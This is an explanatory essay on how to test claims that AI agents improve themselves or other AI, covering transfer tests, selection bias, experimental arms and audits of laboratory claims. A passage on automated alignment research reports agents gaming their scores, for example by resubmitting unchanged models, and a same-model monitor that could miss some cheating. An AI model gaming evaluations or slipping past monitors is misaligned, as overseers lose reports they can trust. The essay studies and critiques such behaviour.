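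Unlike the other two seeds, the first hyperagent already had an editor with string replacement, so the recursive gain in this system can't have come from acquiring one. That makes the gain better evidence that improvers can get better in other ways. Zhang and colleagues point to two inventions in particular. One is a performance tracker, which compares the average score of the last five agents with that of the previous five. The other is a memory that stores explanations and plans as well as scores.

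An entry in this memory describes the paper reviewer from round 55 as accurate but too harsh, because it accepted only 25% of papers. The agent from round 64 was more balanced. By round 66, a change had made the reviewer too lenient, and it accepted 94% of papers, so the hyperagent recorded a plan to add explicit reasons for rejection. Without such notes, an improver could easily keep overcorrecting in both directions.

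### Giving the old and new improvers the same job

An evolving improver and a fixed one end up editing different agents, so the control can't measure their ability on equal terms. A better test gives two improvers the same starting agent and the same number of attempts. Zhang and colleagues did this with a measure called improvement@k, or imp@k. For an improver M and a starting executor A,

imp@k(M, A) = S(A*) − S(A).

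S is the score on test tasks, and A* is whichever of up to k new agents scores highest on separate validation tasks. The improver M may edit A and its descendants but stays fixed itself. If an evolved improver has a higher imp@k than the original, it is better at improving A.

They tested improvers from the paper-review and robot runs on grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, which those improvers had never encountered. From each of five runs, they chose a hyperagent whose descendants had gained a lot over it, with a discount for gains that took many generations. They then transferred its executor, its improver or both, and allowed 50 attempts:

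| Transferred from the earlier runs | Median imp@50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Executor only | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| Improver only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

This is the best evidence in any of these papers that an agent became a better improver. On a new task, with the same starting executor and the same number of attempts, the original improver usually gained nothing and the evolved one gained about 62 points. The transferred executor made little difference. These results rule out the explanation that the evolved improver did well only because it inherited a better agent.

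The size of the gain is harder to interpret because the starting agent again scored zero due to its output format. Picking one of the four grades at random in the right format would score about 25%, and always picking the most common grade could score more. The base model might do much better than that if only its format were corrected. An improver that had already dealt with a format problem in paper review could have applied the same lesson here.

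To find out what else the evolved improver learned, an experimenter could fix the format by hand and compare the two improvers again. The closest published experiment starts from ProofAutoGrader, which already gives usable answers. The evolved improver added 3 points in 200 rounds, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the original improver would have added. An experimenter could also give the original improver a memory and a performance tracker written by people. If it did as well as the evolved one, we would know which inventions mattered and how easily an engineer could supply them.

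For comparison, Zhang and colleagues transferred agents from the DGM version with hand-adapted instructions, and these agents had an imp@50 of zero. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the DGM's gains outside coding came from the adapted instructions and not from better improvers. That may be true, but the DGM's instruction step does not seem to have been adapted to mathematics in this test, and a capable improver given instructions for the wrong task could also score zero.

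The transfer result doesn't show that gains compound either. Zhang and colleagues continued the search from the transferred hyperagents and let the improver keep evolving. After 200 rounds the median score was 0.640, compared with 0.610 for hyperagents that started from scratch, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The transferred improver had already reached 0.630 in 50 rounds without changing. It gave the search a large head start, but letting it evolve over four times as many rounds added about one correct answer on the 100 test problems. Scores may be hard to raise above this level, since ProofAutoGrader scores 0.670.

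### Whether better agents are better improvers

Most of these searches choose which agents to develop by their task scores. That makes sense only if agents that do better on tasks are also better improvers. The DGM relies on this assumption, but its run has some counterexamples. Two of the winner's ancestors, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that always followed the top score might have dropped both.

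Wenyi Wang, Piotr Piękos and colleagues built the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) around this problem. They argue that an agent's benchmark score doesn't necessarily indicate its potential for self-improvement, so they judge agents by their descendants. Their measure, clade metaproductivity, combines the benchmark results of an agent's descendants, and the search uses it to decide which agent to edit next. The "Huxley" in the system's name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who used "clade" to mean an ancestor and all its descendants.

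For example, suppose agent X solves 50% of its tasks, and its three children together solve 54 of 180 (30%). Agent Y solves 40%, and its three children together solve 81 of 180 (45%). The DGM's formula would choose X over Y in about 65% of draws, because X has the higher score and both have the same number of children. A measure based on descendants would favor Y because its children succeed more often.

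That is a sensible way to run a search, but it doesn't measure only the ability to improve agents, because children inherit their parent's code. An agent that solves 45% of tasks and makes almost useless edits may have children that solve 46%. Another agent may solve 25% and have children that solve 35%. The first agent has more successful children, although the second made improvements ten times as large. The rule that Zhang and colleagues used to choose hyperagents for transfer measures this ability better because it counts the gain over the agent's own score. It still somewhat favors weak agents, because they have more easy fixes left.

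The DGM's Polyglot results show that an agent's ability to solve coding tasks can be only loosely connected to its ability to improve agents. Claude wrote the changes in those runs, and the final harness raised Claude's own Polyglot score by only 1.3 points. Yet letting improved agents write the changes added 10 points to o3-mini's score on the search tasks. It is surprising that a harness that barely helps Claude solve coding exercises should help it so much with editing an agent.

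One explanation is that the two jobs require different skills. A Polyglot exercise mostly involves writing one file from scratch, while improving an agent means changing a larger program without breaking it. A better file editor could help a lot with the second job and hardly at all with the first. The other explanation is luck, since 10 points on fifty tasks is five exercises. If the jobs do require different skills, Polyglot scores are a poor guide to an agent's ability to improve agents, and if the result was luck, the recursive gain on Polyglot is smaller than it looks.

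An experimenter could test the assumption by measuring imp@k for agents saved at different stages of one run. Each agent would edit an identical copy of the seed, with the same diagnoser and number of attempts. If agents with higher task scores also have higher imp@k, the assumption holds for that benchmark. Evaluating 20 attempts from each of six agents on 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini would cost about $600, plus the cost of diagnosis and editing. The agents should include a few with low scores but successful descendants, because a search guided by task scores is most likely to neglect them.

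## Combining the tests in one experiment

Researchers have run the tests described so far on different agents and benchmarks, with different budgets, so it is hard to compare the value of a stronger diagnoser in one system with the recursive gain in another. A team with its own agent can avoid this problem by running all the tests from one seed agent on one set of tasks. Most of the comparisons can then share a baseline, which also saves money.

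Few published studies combine even some of these checks. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined 90 studies whose authors call their own systems recursively self-improving. Only six tested intermediate versions from the search on separate tasks, repeated the whole search, and included a baseline with an equal budget. These counts are approximate because an AI assistant did most of the classification, and people who checked a sample found many errors.

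### Seven arms

The team runs each of the experiment's seven arms several times. In the bug-fixing example, Model A attempts the bugs in every arm, and Model B is the stronger model.

| Arm | Who diagnoses failures | Who writes the changes | Hints in the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed agent | nobody | nobody | none |
| Repeated sampling | nobody | nobody | none |
| One model | Model A | latest agent, with Model A | yes |
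| Fixed improver | Model A | seed agent, with Model A | yes |
| Stronger diagnoser | Model B | latest agent, with Model A | yes |
| Stronger improver | Model A | latest agent, with Model B | yes |
| No hints | Model A | latest agent, with Model A | no |

The one-model arm is the baseline for most comparisons. *HarnessCompass* also uses the same model in every role, so that the gain can't come from a stronger improver or diagnoser. In the no-hints arm, the prompts still include the file locations and what the agent may edit, but no advice on what to improve.

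The repeated-sampling arm tests whether the search improved the agent beyond making it use more computation. An evolved agent often works longer on each task than the seed agent, which could use the same budget to try each bug two or three times. The seed agent must then choose which repair to submit without seeing the hidden tests, perhaps by writing its own. The team should set the number of tries so that this arm spends as much per bug as the evolved agents do. A stricter version also adds the cost of the search to the seed agent's budget. If a search costs $400 and the final test has 400 bugs, the seed agent gets another dollar per bug.

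*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares four ways to use the same budget: independent attempts, revisions of earlier attempts, changes to a shared harness, and changes to a separate harness for each task. The comparison is meant to distinguish reusable improvements from solutions that a search happened to find for the tasks it was scored on.

### What each comparison measures

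All arms need the same final tasks, time limits and reasoning settings. The last column lists what else the team must keep equal.

| Comparison | Contribution it estimates | Also keep equal |
|---|---|---|
| One model minus seed agent | The whole gain without a stronger model | Nothing further |
| One model minus repeated sampling | The gain beyond extra computation | Spending per final task |
| One model minus fixed improver | The recursive gain | Diagnoser, hints, number of candidates, selection rule |
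| Stronger diagnoser minus one model | Model B's diagnoses | Prompts, logs, privileged information, number of candidates, selection rule |
| Stronger improver minus one model | Model B's edits | Prompts, editable files, number of candidates, selection rule |
| One model minus no hints | People's advice in the prompts | Both models, number of candidates, selection rule |

The team can't always match both the number of candidates and the budget, because Model B costs more per candidate. They can let the one-model search run longer and save its best agent twice, once when it has tried as many candidates as the Model B search and again when it has spent as much. Comparing the Model B search's best agent with the first saved agent shows what Model B adds for the same number of candidates, and comparing it with the second shows whether Model B is worth its price.

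After the runs, the team can also give the first and final improvers identical copies of the seed agent, as in the imp@k test. Chen and colleagues report that only 4 of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver did this with matched budgets. In one of them, MetaRSI, the updated improver added 7.2 points to a released system and the original added 4.9. In another system, AIDE², the discovered improver showed no advantage over the human-engineered one. They finished at 0.780 and 0.782, respectively, over three runs each, which the AIDE² paper calls inconclusive.

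### Selection and the final tasks

The experiment needs three separate sets of tasks. The diagnoser reads failures from the search tasks, the team uses the selection tasks to choose which version to report, and the final tasks stay unused until the team has made that choice. Of the 90 studies, 60% evaluated their systems on tasks they had not used for selection. In the sample that people checked, only 45% did.

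A loop can report a large gain even if none of its edits helps. Chen and colleagues work out the average size of this false gain for a loop that tries N useless candidates and accepts any that beats the current best score:

expected false gain = σ × m,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one score and m is the average maximum of N + 1 draws from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the loop uses fifty bugs and one outcome in five changes when a run is repeated, so that σ is √(0.1/50), or 4.5 points. With ten useless candidates, m is 1.59. The loop will accept about two of them and report a gain of 7 points. With 99 candidates, m is 2.51 and the false gain is 11 points. The expected gain on unused tasks is zero in both cases.

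The formula assumes independent errors, so real loops may differ, but the effect does occur in practice. Of 23 top candidates re-evaluated in the Athanor system, 19 had a first score higher than the average of their later scores. A team can measure the effect in its own loop by giving the diagnoser shuffled feedback and seeing how much the search score still rises.

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, designed a loop to resist this problem. They first score the unchanged harness several times to measure the noise. On coding tasks, an edit whose gain is within the noise needs another justification, such as a lower cost. A critic also rejects edits that contain details specific to the search benchmark, and later rounds allow fewer edits at once. One experiment started from an agent for legal work, and Xia and colleagues tested the results on 40 unused legal tasks and on three other benchmarks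 of professional work:

| Harness | Legal tasks used in the search | Unused legal tasks | Average of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Search without RRSI's restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

The three evolved harnesses differ little in their scores on the unused legal tasks, but they differ more on the other benchmarks. Meta-Harness had written 730 words of instructions that restated how the legal benchmark grades its tasks. Such instructions help on any task graded the same way, including unused ones. Testing on unused tasks from the same benchmark is therefore enough to support the claim that an agent got better at that benchmark, but the claim that it got better in general also requires tests on other benchmarks.

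Not counting repeat runs, RRSI's largest gains were 14.1 points on tasks used in the search and 4.7 points on other tasks. The paper's abstract gives 6.0 and 4.3, but its tables contain these larger gains. The 14.1 and 4.7 come from different runs, so their ratio doesn't show how much of a gain transfers. The harness that gained 14.1 points on Terminal-Bench with Gemini 3.5 Flash gained 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. The 4.7-point gain was on JobBench, a benchmark of office work, with a harness that had gained only 1.1 points on its search tasks.

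In the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 filled every role, so those gains didn't require a stronger model. For the Gemini run, the paper mentions only a change of executor. If Claude still wrote the edits, a stronger improver contributed to the 14.1 points. RRSI's evolved harness also used about 55% more tokens per legal task than the seed harness, enough for the seed agent to retry about half the tasks. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain from evolution comes from extra computation, but their tables include no repeated-sampling arm to show how much.

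Harnesses found by other searches have transferred well without RRSI's restrictions. *ModularRSI* (2026) evolved one harness on tasks related to Terminal-Bench and another on coding tasks related to SWE-bench Verified. The first raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 73.4% to 75.8%, and the second raised it to 76.4%. When the second harness was tested on Terminal-Bench, less than half of the gain transferred.

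Testing on new tasks doesn't help if the same flawed judge grades both the search and the final test. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which a model's own judge passed 72% of its outputs at first and 94% later, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. The bug-fixing experiment avoids this problem because hidden tests grade the repairs. A team that uses a model as a judge should check a sample of its verdicts against those of experts.

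### Why the run is the unit

Suppose the one-model arm produces one agent, which attempts 1,000 final tasks. The team may be able to measure that agent precisely, but it has only one observation to support a claim about the method.

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for agents that write lessons into a memory as they work through a list of tasks. It tested two such methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, on three web-browsing benchmarks. GPT-5-mini did the tasks and wrote the memories, and each version ran three times.

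On the 180 tasks in WebArena that use GitLab, a site for managing code, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without a memory and by 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Across all groups of tasks, the standard deviation between runs rose in 17 of 24 comparisons, fell in five and stayed the same in two. A standard deviation based on three runs is typically off by about half, so none of these comparisons is convincing alone. The overall pattern is more convincing, although both methods are compared with the same 12 baseline values, so one unusually low value would count twice.

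The outcomes of tasks within a run are not independent, because a small accident can affect the rest of the run. For example, when the map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated a distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a globe. Occasionally the estimate was right, so the agent stored the method and used it on later tasks. The earlier this happened, the more often the agent used the formula.

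The order of the tasks mattered too. In WebArena's default order, which starts with easier tasks, ReasoningBank raised the average score from 54.8% to 56.3%, but the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). In two shuffled orders, the agent with ReasoningBank scored 49.8% and 50.7%, on average about 4.5 points below the agent without a memory. Giving the agent grading details, error messages and clearer instructions when it wrote its memories recovered part of the loss.

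However, ReasoningBank scored slightly higher on VisualWebArena in both shuffled orders than in the default one. Ye and colleagues also list one set of scores for the agent without a memory, not one for each order. If some tasks change a website that later tasks use, a new order could lower even that agent's score. A team should therefore shuffle the tasks for each run and use the same set of orders in every arm, including the seed arm.

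Some methods give much more consistent results between runs. When Xia and colleagues repeated each of their main searches once, the two final scores differed by 1.8 points on Terminal-Bench and by at most 0.6 on the other eight sets of tasks. The spread depends on the system, so a team has to measure it on its own system before deciding how many runs it needs.

### How many attempts and how many runs

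The *SelfSearch* ablation with DeepSeek shows how much data a small difference requires. The full system solved 86.7% of its tasks and the version with a fixed improver solved 83.8%, with 240 attempts each. If all attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.867 × 0.133/240 + 0.838 × 0.162/240) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.9-point difference runs from about −3 to +9.

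The number of independent attempts that each arm needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a difference between 83.5% and 86.5%, each arm needs about 2,200 attempts.

Comparing the arms task by task reduces this number, because tasks that both agents solve or both fail no longer add noise. If the agents have different outcomes on a share D of the tasks, and d is the difference in their success rates, the team needs

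n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − d²)/d².

For a 3-point difference, that is about 1,700 tasks if D is 20% and about 860 if D is 10%.

Repeated attempts at the same tasks add less information than new tasks. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the agent without a memory solved 65.4% of WebArena tasks at least once in three runs and 43.3% every time, so only 22% of tasks had mixed results. With outcomes this consistent, 360 attempts, three at each of 120 tasks, estimate the score on new tasks about as precisely as 150 independent attempts would. Pairing removes much of this problem, since a hard task is usually hard for both agents.

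Differences between searches make the uncertainty larger. If each arm has R runs and each finished agent makes m independent attempts, the standard error of the difference is

√[2(τ² + s²/m)/R],

where τ is the standard deviation of the finished agents' true success rates and s is the standard deviation of a single attempt, about 36 points at a success rate of 85%. Suppose τ is 2 points and the team can afford 2,400 final attempts per arm. If they all come from one agent, the standard error is 3.0 points. With 240 attempts from each of ten agents, it falls to 1.4. The SelfSearch ablation had only one search per arm, so 3.2 points understates the uncertainty about whether an evolving improver helps.

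The next table shows how many runs each arm needs for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. The middle row uses the DGM's standard deviation on Polyglot.

| Standard deviation of final scores between runs | Runs needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 |
| 2.3 points | 11 |
| 5 points | 45 |

The team should also choose its main comparison in advance. With six independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 26%.

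### When contributions don't add up

Each arm in this design changes one thing, but the separate effects may not add up to the effect of changing everything at once. If Model B's diagnoses and the hints both point the agent to its crude file editor, either one may be enough, and having both adds little. The combined effect can also be larger than the sum, because a better programmer helps little when a poor diagnosis leads it to build the wrong feature.

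The easiest check is to add an arm in which Model B both diagnoses failures and writes changes. This arm completes a two-by-two table with the one-model, stronger-diagnoser and stronger-improver arms, so the team can calculate the interaction the same way as for models and harnesses.

A full factorial design tests every combination. With two possible diagnosers, two possible models for the improver, hints on or off, and an evolving or fixed improver, there are 16 combinations. Running each twice takes 32 searches. This design is efficient because every search contributes to the estimate of each factor's effect. To measure the diagnoser's effect, for example, the team compares the 16 searches that used Model B with the 16 that used Model A. If the standard deviation between runs is 2.3 points, that difference has a standard error of 0.8 points. Dividing the 32 searches among a baseline and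 four arms with one change each would give a standard error of about 1.3 points.

However, the factorial design measures average effects, and an average over runs with and without Model B may not describe any system that people would use. The design also estimates the interaction between two factors less precisely, with a standard error of 1.6 points in this example.

Whether to run a full factorial design usually depends on cost. A search and its final test cost less than $9 with SelfSearch, so 32 runs would cost less than $300. With the DGM, at $22,000 per run on SWE-bench, they would cost about $700,000. Spending that much makes sense only if the team has to choose among many combinations and expects strong interactions. Otherwise, the money is better spent on one extra arm for the most likely interaction.

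### Reading a full set of results

Suppose the team has run all seven arms and the extra one ten times each. Every search tried forty candidates. The final test has 400 bugs that played no part in any search, and nobody intervened during the runs. These are the average success rates, with the reported agent's score on its search tasks for comparison:

| Arm | Search tasks | Final tasks |
|---|---|---|
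| Seed agent | 41% | 40.0% |
| Repeated sampling | not run | 44.0% |
| One model | 61% | 52.0% |
| Fixed improver | 58% | 50.5% |
| Stronger diagnoser | 66% | 56.5% |
| Stronger improver | 67% | 53.0% |
| No hints | 55% | 47.5% |
| Model B in both roles | 71% | 61.0% |

Final scores have a standard deviation between runs of 2.5 points in the arms with a search and 1.5 points in the two arms without one. The 95% margin of error is therefore about 2.3 points for a difference between two search arms, and about 2.0 points for a difference between a search arm and an arm without one.

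The self-generated gain is 12.0 points, the one-model arm's improvement over the seed agent on the final tasks. The arm's 20-point gain on the search tasks overstates this, partly because selection favored lucky scores and partly because some edits helped only with the bugs in those tasks.

With repeated sampling, the seed agent gained 4.0 points just by trying each bug more often. The search therefore added 8.0 points beyond what repeated sampling achieved for the same spending per bug. If the team expects to fix only a few hundred bugs, it should also include the cost of the search in this comparison.

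The agent gained 12 points when improved agents acted as the improver and 10.5 points with a fixed improver, so most of the gain didn't depend on recursion. The 1.5-point difference has a confidence interval from about −0.8 to 3.8. The team therefore can't claim that improved agents made better improvers, but it can't rule out a modest benefit either. Detecting a true difference of 1.5 points would take about 45 runs per arm.

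**Stronger diagnoser.** Model B's diagnoses added 4.5 points, well outside the margin of error. Model A therefore missed useful lessons in its failures. The team could look for these lessons by comparing the two models' diagnoses of the same transcripts.

**Stronger improver.** Model B's edits added 6 points on the search tasks but only 1.0 on the final tasks, which is within the margin of error. Model B may have been better at writing fixes for the particular bugs in the search. A team looking only at the search scores would have ranked this arm above the stronger-diagnoser arm.

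**Removing the hints** lowered the gain over the seed agent by 4.5 points, to 7.5. The model can improve its harness without being told where to look, but people's hints still account for more than a third of the 12-point one-model gain. The team shouldn't subtract both these 4.5 points and the 4.0 points for repeated sampling from the 12, because a hint such as "check the repair before submitting it" might work partly by making the agent do more work on each bug.

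The arm with Model B in both roles scored 9.0 points higher than the one-model arm, although using Model B only for diagnosis added 4.5 points and using it only for edits added 1.0. The interaction is 3.5 points, with a confidence interval from about 0.3 to 6.7, so it is probably real but could be small. Model B's edits added 1.0 point when Model A diagnosed the failures and 4.5 points when Model B did. Without this arm, the team might have decided that a stronger improver wasn't worth paying for.

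## Reading laboratories' claims that AI is improving AI

AI companies make the boldest claims about AI improving AI, but outsiders usually can't run the controls needed to check them. A swap test requires the models, transcripts and computers, which mostly stay inside the company. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research center CSET, evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. A reader can still use what a company publishes to fill in a role table, identify any missing comparison, and judge how much the claim depends on it.

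### Claude as an alignment researcher

One experiment from August 2026 has enough published detail to audit. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Anthropic's Claude search for ways to train bad behavior out of other models. The researchers chose ten behaviors, including deception and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's false belief.

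For each behavior, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a literature survey and the other agents' results, then wrote a training method. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

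closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline).

The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these shares, which heavily penalizes neglecting one benchmark. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 4% of three gaps scores about 22%, although the ordinary average is 35%.

The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. All ten leading methods beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. Most of the methods chosen for further testing also did better in Petri, an audit in which one model invents scenarios to provoke the bad behavior and a judge model grades the responses.

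The agents weren't allowed to train the small models on text from Claude or any larger model, which rules out simple copying. But a stronger model still designed every fix, so one system was optimizing another. Anthropic has released the code, so outsiders could run a swap test with a weaker model.

Some of the published comparisons overstate Claude's advantage over human researchers. For deception, Anthropic's summary shows Claude closing 85% of the gap and human researchers closing 20%. The 85% is an average over several runs and presumably uses the best method from each. The 20% is an average over the proposals of six people, who had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. In the same summary, Claude's best method is 20% ahead of the best human proposal. If that uses the same measure, the best human proposal closed roughly 60% to 70% of the gap.

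Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge both problems. They don't treat the human baseline as a direct comparison, and they note that picking the best of about 150 noisy scores biases Claude's result upward. A fairer test would give people as many scored attempts as Claude and have agents write their code.

Anthropic's summary also says the fixes work "without degrading capabilities", but scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell for all ten reported methods, five of them by 9.5 to 12.0 points. The capability check did not flag these drops because it reliably detects only those larger than about 11 to 13 points. If training had no effect on IFEval, all ten scores would fall about one time in a thousand, or somewhat more often because several methods share a base model. The paper's earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said the methods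 preserved general capability. The later version says they "largely" preserve it and drops "Reliably" from the title.

### What people supplied

People chose the ten behaviors, checked the benchmarks by hand, picked models with room to improve and wrote the rules. They also paid for the computing. In each of two longer runs on larger models, twelve agents had eight H100 GPUs apiece for a week, or about 16,000 GPU-hours in total.

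In one test, agents had to reduce prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing, but saw their score on only one benchmark. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 2.0% on a second, and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. The general improvement in the main experiment therefore depended on people giving the agents several benchmarks.

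Published research probably helped too. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same known technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Among agents without internet access, those with a literature review closed 29.4% of the gap, compared with 20.7% for those without one. But each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs differed by more than this 8.7-point difference.

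Chen, Wen and Kirchner also compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 that didn't, and found similar results. They suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That is plausible for choosing a first idea, but the agents in both groups could read the same human research, and people had already decided what counted as success.

Good benchmarks are hardest to build for the problems that matter most. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that much alignment research involves tasks that people can't easily check. Automated research on such tasks could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

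Agents also tried to game their scores. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported results came from confirmed cheating. But the monitor was itself Opus 4.8, so the count would exclude any type of cheating that Opus 4.8 doesn't recognize.

### A weaker model improving a stronger one

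In a further run, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Opus 4.8. This version had received some initial alignment-related training but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one measure of ability, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and the early Opus 4.8 scores 158.

| | Main experiment | Sonnet 5 run |
|---|---|---|
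| Model being improved | Small open models | Early Opus 4.8 |
| Improver | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 |
| What the improver could change | Training method and data | Training data only |
| Score used in the search | Several public benchmarks | Petri audit of all ten behaviors |
| Source of the main reported score | The same benchmarks, plus separate tests | The same audit |

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after full alignment training. Sonnet 5 was weaker overall than the model it improved, so the gain can't be explained by help from a generally stronger model. This run is therefore better evidence that AI can help to improve its successors than the main experiment is.

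However, Sonnet 5 may have known better than the early Opus 4.8 how Anthropic wants a model to behave, which was the one area that mattered. Sonnet 5 was a released model, so it had presumably been through Anthropic's alignment training. Having the early Opus 4.8 write its own training data would test whether Sonnet 5 had this advantage.

Selection probably inflated the 65% too, since it is the best of more than 50 scores on the audit used in the search. The released Opus 4.8 didn't get its 72% from this search. Auditing both models again, with scenarios and a judge that the search didn't use, would give a fairer comparison.

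Anthropic calls the winning solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. The paper instead compares the solution's roughly 2,400 training examples with about 300,000 preference pairs for the open model Tülu 3 (125 times as many) and over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat (about 580 times as many). Anthropic's production training also has to cover far more than ten behaviors, so neither comparison is between two ways of doing the same job.

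The run also did not test for a recursive gain. Sonnet 5 improved Opus 4.8's behavior, not its ability to do research, and the improved Opus 4.8 was not then used to improve another model.

### What it means for Claude to "lead" 26% of research

Anthropic also measures how much of its own research Claude does, using an R&D Automation Index based on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL4, the "leads" level, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude reached that level for 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work was at AL5.

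Anthropic's own models made the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. If the rating model changed between February and August, or tends to overrate Claude's part, some of the rise could come from the measurement. It would help to have one model rate records from both months with the dates hidden, and to check a sample of the ratings against the judgments of people who did the work. Anthropic intends the index to be reproducible and validated by third parties, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026).

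Even perfect ratings wouldn't show how much faster research was going. Suppose Claude takes over tasks that used to fill 26% of researchers' time and finishes them instantly, while everything else takes as long as before. Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up when a share p of the work becomes s times faster:

speed-up = 1/(1 − p + p/s).

If AI did 26% of the research instantly (p = 0.26, s unlimited) and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The speedup could be larger if AI also helped with the rest, and The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that AI collaborated on more than 90% of the research. But AI may not speed up some steps. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

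The share can also rise without AI replacing any human work. If people do 100 tasks and Claude leads 35 more that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude leads 26% of the 135 tasks. Those extra tasks might be valuable experiments or might hardly matter, and a simple count of tasks would not show which.

Readers also can't tell from a growing share when AI will surpass human researchers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) reports that an unnamed Anthropic contact told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this was nine months away. The contact gave no details of the model, the evaluation or the evidence, so an auditor can't check the prediction.

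### Training code that runs 52 times faster

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside companies. In one of its internal tests, Anthropic asks Claude to speed up the training code for a small model as much as possible while ensuring that the code still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026.

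This is strong evidence that newer models are better at a useful research engineering task. But the two results come from different base models, and the test can't show whether AI, people or more computing power made the newer model better.

A 52-fold speed-up on this task doesn't make research 52 times as fast either. A run that took an hour would take 20 minutes with the first result and 69 seconds with the second. That saves researchers a lot of time if they spend most of it waiting for such runs, but little if they spend most of it deciding what to try. People also provided the goal, the starting code and the checks, so Claude didn't have to decide what was worth speeding up.

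### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI claims in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities.

Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. If agents succeeded at 80 out of 100 tasks of that length, for example, they would have completed fewer than 40 without help. An agent that needs one correction in an afternoon can still save a lot of time.

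The system's independence depends on what the people did. Approving access to a file takes little expertise, but pointing out that an experiment can't answer its question may be the most important part of the work. A log of human interventions, with replays of a sample of tasks, would help readers tell these cases apart.

### What "attributable to AI" requires

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report that accompanies the model, finds no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. To reach such a conclusion, Anthropic needs to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help:

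acceleration attributable to AI = actual progress/progress without AI.

Suppose a capability score used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 24. Progress is 1.6 times as fast, but companies have also bought more chips and hired more people. If the extra chips and staff would have raised progress to 20 points a year without AI, AI has made it only 1.2 times as fast. New ideas may also have become harder to find. If progress would have slowed to 12 points a year without AI, AI has doubled it, which is more than the measured 1.6-fold increase.

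In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam, a sceptic, reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If AI were greatly accelerating AI research, these tasks would be one of the first places to look for improvement, so flat results are a fair objection to claims based on lines of code or AI's share of the work. The laboratories can reply that those measures pick up changes in how research is done before the results appear, and that progress may be steady only because AI is already making up for harder problems. To settle the dispute, both sides would need to know how fast research would progress without AI, and neither does.

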